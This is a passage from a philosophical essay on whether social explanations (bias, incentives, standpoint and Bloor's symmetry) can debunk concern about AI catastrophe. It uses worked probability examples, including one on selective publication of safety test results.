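The probability doesn't fall below 10% in either case. It would do so only if the group were more likely to believe in the risk when it is not real than when it is, which would make the group anti-reliable in Klement's sense. For example, if the group believed in the risk 60% of the time when it is real and 80% of the time when it is not, the probability would fall to about 8%. But the biases that critics describe, such as a taste for science fiction or a fear of losing status, would make people worry too easily, and wouldn't make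 them worry less when the danger is real.

Debunking can still change an outsider's mind. If she raised her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 25% because she trusted the group, learning that its members would be worried whether or not the danger was real should bring her back to 10%. That is a large drop, though a 10% chance would still be alarming. The group's bias gives her no reason to go lower, because the 10% came from everything else she knew.

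The number of people who believe something matters less than how they came to believe it. If two groups each have the 60% and 20% rates above and reach their conclusions separately, hearing from the first raises the probability from 10% to 25%, and hearing from the second raises it to 50%. If the second group copied the first, the probability stays at 25%. A thousand people who learned about AI risk from the same few websites may therefore provide little more evidence than a handful. Worry among people who reached it by other routes, such as Norbert Wiener in 1960 or researchers educated in Asia, is more informative, as long as they did not get the idea from the same sources.

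A group's biases matter most when it also controls the evidence. Suppose a safety test has a 50% chance of an alarming result if the risk is real and a 10% chance if it is not. A single alarming result would raise the probability that the risk is real from 10% to 36%. But suppose the group ran ten tests, published one alarming result and withheld the others. The chance of getting at least one alarming result is 99.9% if the risk is real and 65% if it is not, so the published result should raise the probability only to about 15%. Outsiders can guard against this by asking how many tests the group ran and whether people with no stake in the answer can repeat them. The same questions apply to a company that publishes only its reassuring results.

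### What ideas do and what groups overlook

Some writers who study the origins of ideas are more interested in the ideas' effects than in whether they are true. Srinivasan reads Nietzsche, Foucault and more recent writers such as the historian Samuel Moyn this way. Moyn has argued that talk of human rights helped to legitimise Western intervention in other countries and allowed inequality to grow. Someone can accept Moyn's argument and still believe that people have human rights.

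Critics of AI safety can ask the same kind of question. Warnings of extinction may attract donors, make a company's products sound powerful, or persuade governments to adopt rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Historians and political scientists can study whether the warnings have these effects. The answer matters whether or not the warnings are true, and it bears directly on the agenda claim.

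Standpoint theory gives another reason to care who belongs to a field. It holds that people's social position affects what they can know, and that people in marginalised positions can understand some matters better. Srinivasan mentions workers who see exploitation where their employers see only a free exchange, and Black women who understand things about race and gender that other people tend to miss.

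The philosopher Sandra Harding applied this idea to science. Researchers are good at catching biases that only some of them have, because rivals point out each other's mistakes, but they tend to miss assumptions they all share, because nobody thinks to question them. Harding called for "strong objectivity", in which researchers examine their own background assumptions as carefully as their data, and start by asking how a problem looks to people the field has left out.

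Alison Wylie, a philosopher who also studies archaeology, defended a more modest version. She claimed that people in some positions may have an advantage on some questions, and that we need evidence to find out which. She did not assume that all women think alike or that oppression automatically makes anyone right. She has discussed Joan Gero's study of research on the early inhabitants of North America. Men dominated the work on mammoth and bison kills and on the finely made spear points that hunters used. Women more often studied plainer stone flakes, whose worn edges showed uses besides hunting, such as processing plants. The men who led the field largely ignored these findings.

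AI safety could have similar blind spots. Many researchers define alignment as making a system do what its developers or users intend. A person whose welfare payments stopped because of a faulty algorithm might immediately ask whose intentions these are, because for her the danger is a machine that does exactly what the authorities want. People could question the definition of a catastrophe in the same way. A researcher may count a future as a success if humanity survives and grows rich, while someone from a people that lost its land and language to colonizers may want to know who survives and who decides how they live.

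These examples support the agenda claim because they are cases of people overlooking things. The archaeologists in Gero's study had an unbalanced picture of early American life, but the mammoth hunts they described did happen. Similarly, a uniform group of safety researchers might neglect surveillance and the concentration of power while being right about the risk of losing control of AI. The debunking claim needs evidence of the opposite error, in which a group sees a danger that isn't there.

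Standpoint theory could help the debunking claim if one of the unexamined assumptions supports the argument for catastrophe itself. Cave suggests one candidate, the belief that greater intelligence naturally brings power over others. People who have seen clever colleagues often lose workplace disputes may find that belief less obvious than people who owe their careers to exam results. This would be a good reason to test the belief, though the test might confirm it. One way to test it would be to study what AI systems would need besides intelligence to overcome human resistance.

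Concern about AI safety is not confined to technical researchers or people educated in the West, which is some evidence that people with different points of view can share it. But most of the researchers surveyed are highly educated professionals who work on AI, so we can learn little from their answers about the standpoints Harding had in mind. Experience of poverty or discrimination gives people more insight into how institutions use AI than into what happens inside a neural network, so a more diverse field would probably improve some parts of safety research more than others.

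### Explaining sceptics the same way

Historians of science used to explain correct theories by the evidence for them, and mistaken ones by politics, religion or ambition. In the 1970s the sociologist David Bloor objected to this double standard and argued that the sociology of knowledge should be symmetrical, explaining true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. Ambition, for example, drives scientists whose theories turn out to be both right and wrong.

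Critics of AI safety often break this rule by attributing concern about AI to people's gender, money and friends, while attributing a lack of concern to good sense. But everyone with an opinion about AI has a social position that could plausibly influence it.

| Group | Possible social cause | Likely effect on estimates of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Friends, grants and jobs that depend on the risk | Higher |
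| AI ethics researchers | Competition for the same attention and money | Lower |
| Academic sceptics | A reputation for being level-headed | Lower |
| AI company staff | Salaries and shares | Lower |
| AI company staff | Pride in building something powerful | Higher |

Pinker, for example, has written popular books arguing that human life has greatly improved, so a critic could say that he has a reputation for optimism to protect. That wouldn't answer his argument that intelligence doesn't imply a desire for power. For the same reason, his remark about alpha males doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence. Safety advocates also break the rule when they attribute all scepticism to ignorance or wishful thinking.

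Treating everyone alike doesn't mean that all their beliefs are equally good. For each group, we can ask how much more likely its members would be to make a claim if it were true than if it were false. If an AI executive would call the company's products safe whether or not they were, the statement is no evidence of their safety. Likewise, a group's worry is no evidence of danger if its members would be worried whether or not the danger was real.

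An employee's warning can be more informative when it goes against their own interests. Suppose an engineer with valuable shares would publicly warn of a catastrophe 30% of the time if the risk is real but only 5% of the time if it is not. The warning would raise an outsider's estimate of the probability that the risk is real from 10% to 40%. But many people take safety jobs at AI companies because they are already worried, and their work seems more important if the risk is high, so they are not reluctant to warn of it. Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, is an example. A warning from an engineer who joined to make chips run faster, and began to worry only after seeing what the models could do, would be stronger evidence.

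Researchers could test some of these explanations by following people as their circumstances change. AI company staff could give confidential estimates of the risk before they join, while they hold shares, and after they leave and sell them. If the estimates rise as soon as people sell their shares, financial interest was probably lowering them. Safety researchers who move to jobs that don't depend on the risk could answer the same questions, as could sceptics who receive a grant to work on safety. People also change jobs because they have changed their minds, so the most useful cases would be moves forced by a layoff or a funder's collapse.

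The demand for symmetry also applies to the critics' own theories. The view that fear of AI expresses patriarchy or capitalism is more common in some university departments than in others, and someone who holds it might not if they had studied engineering. Srinivasan warns that debunking arguments can defeat themselves, because the principles they rely on also have a history. Kahane finds a related problem in ethics, where people use evolution to undermine some moral beliefs while keeping others, although a broader version of the argument would threaten them all. Critics can reply that they have good reasons for their theory, whatever first drew them to it. If so, they should accept the same reply from people who fear AI, and then examine the reasons.
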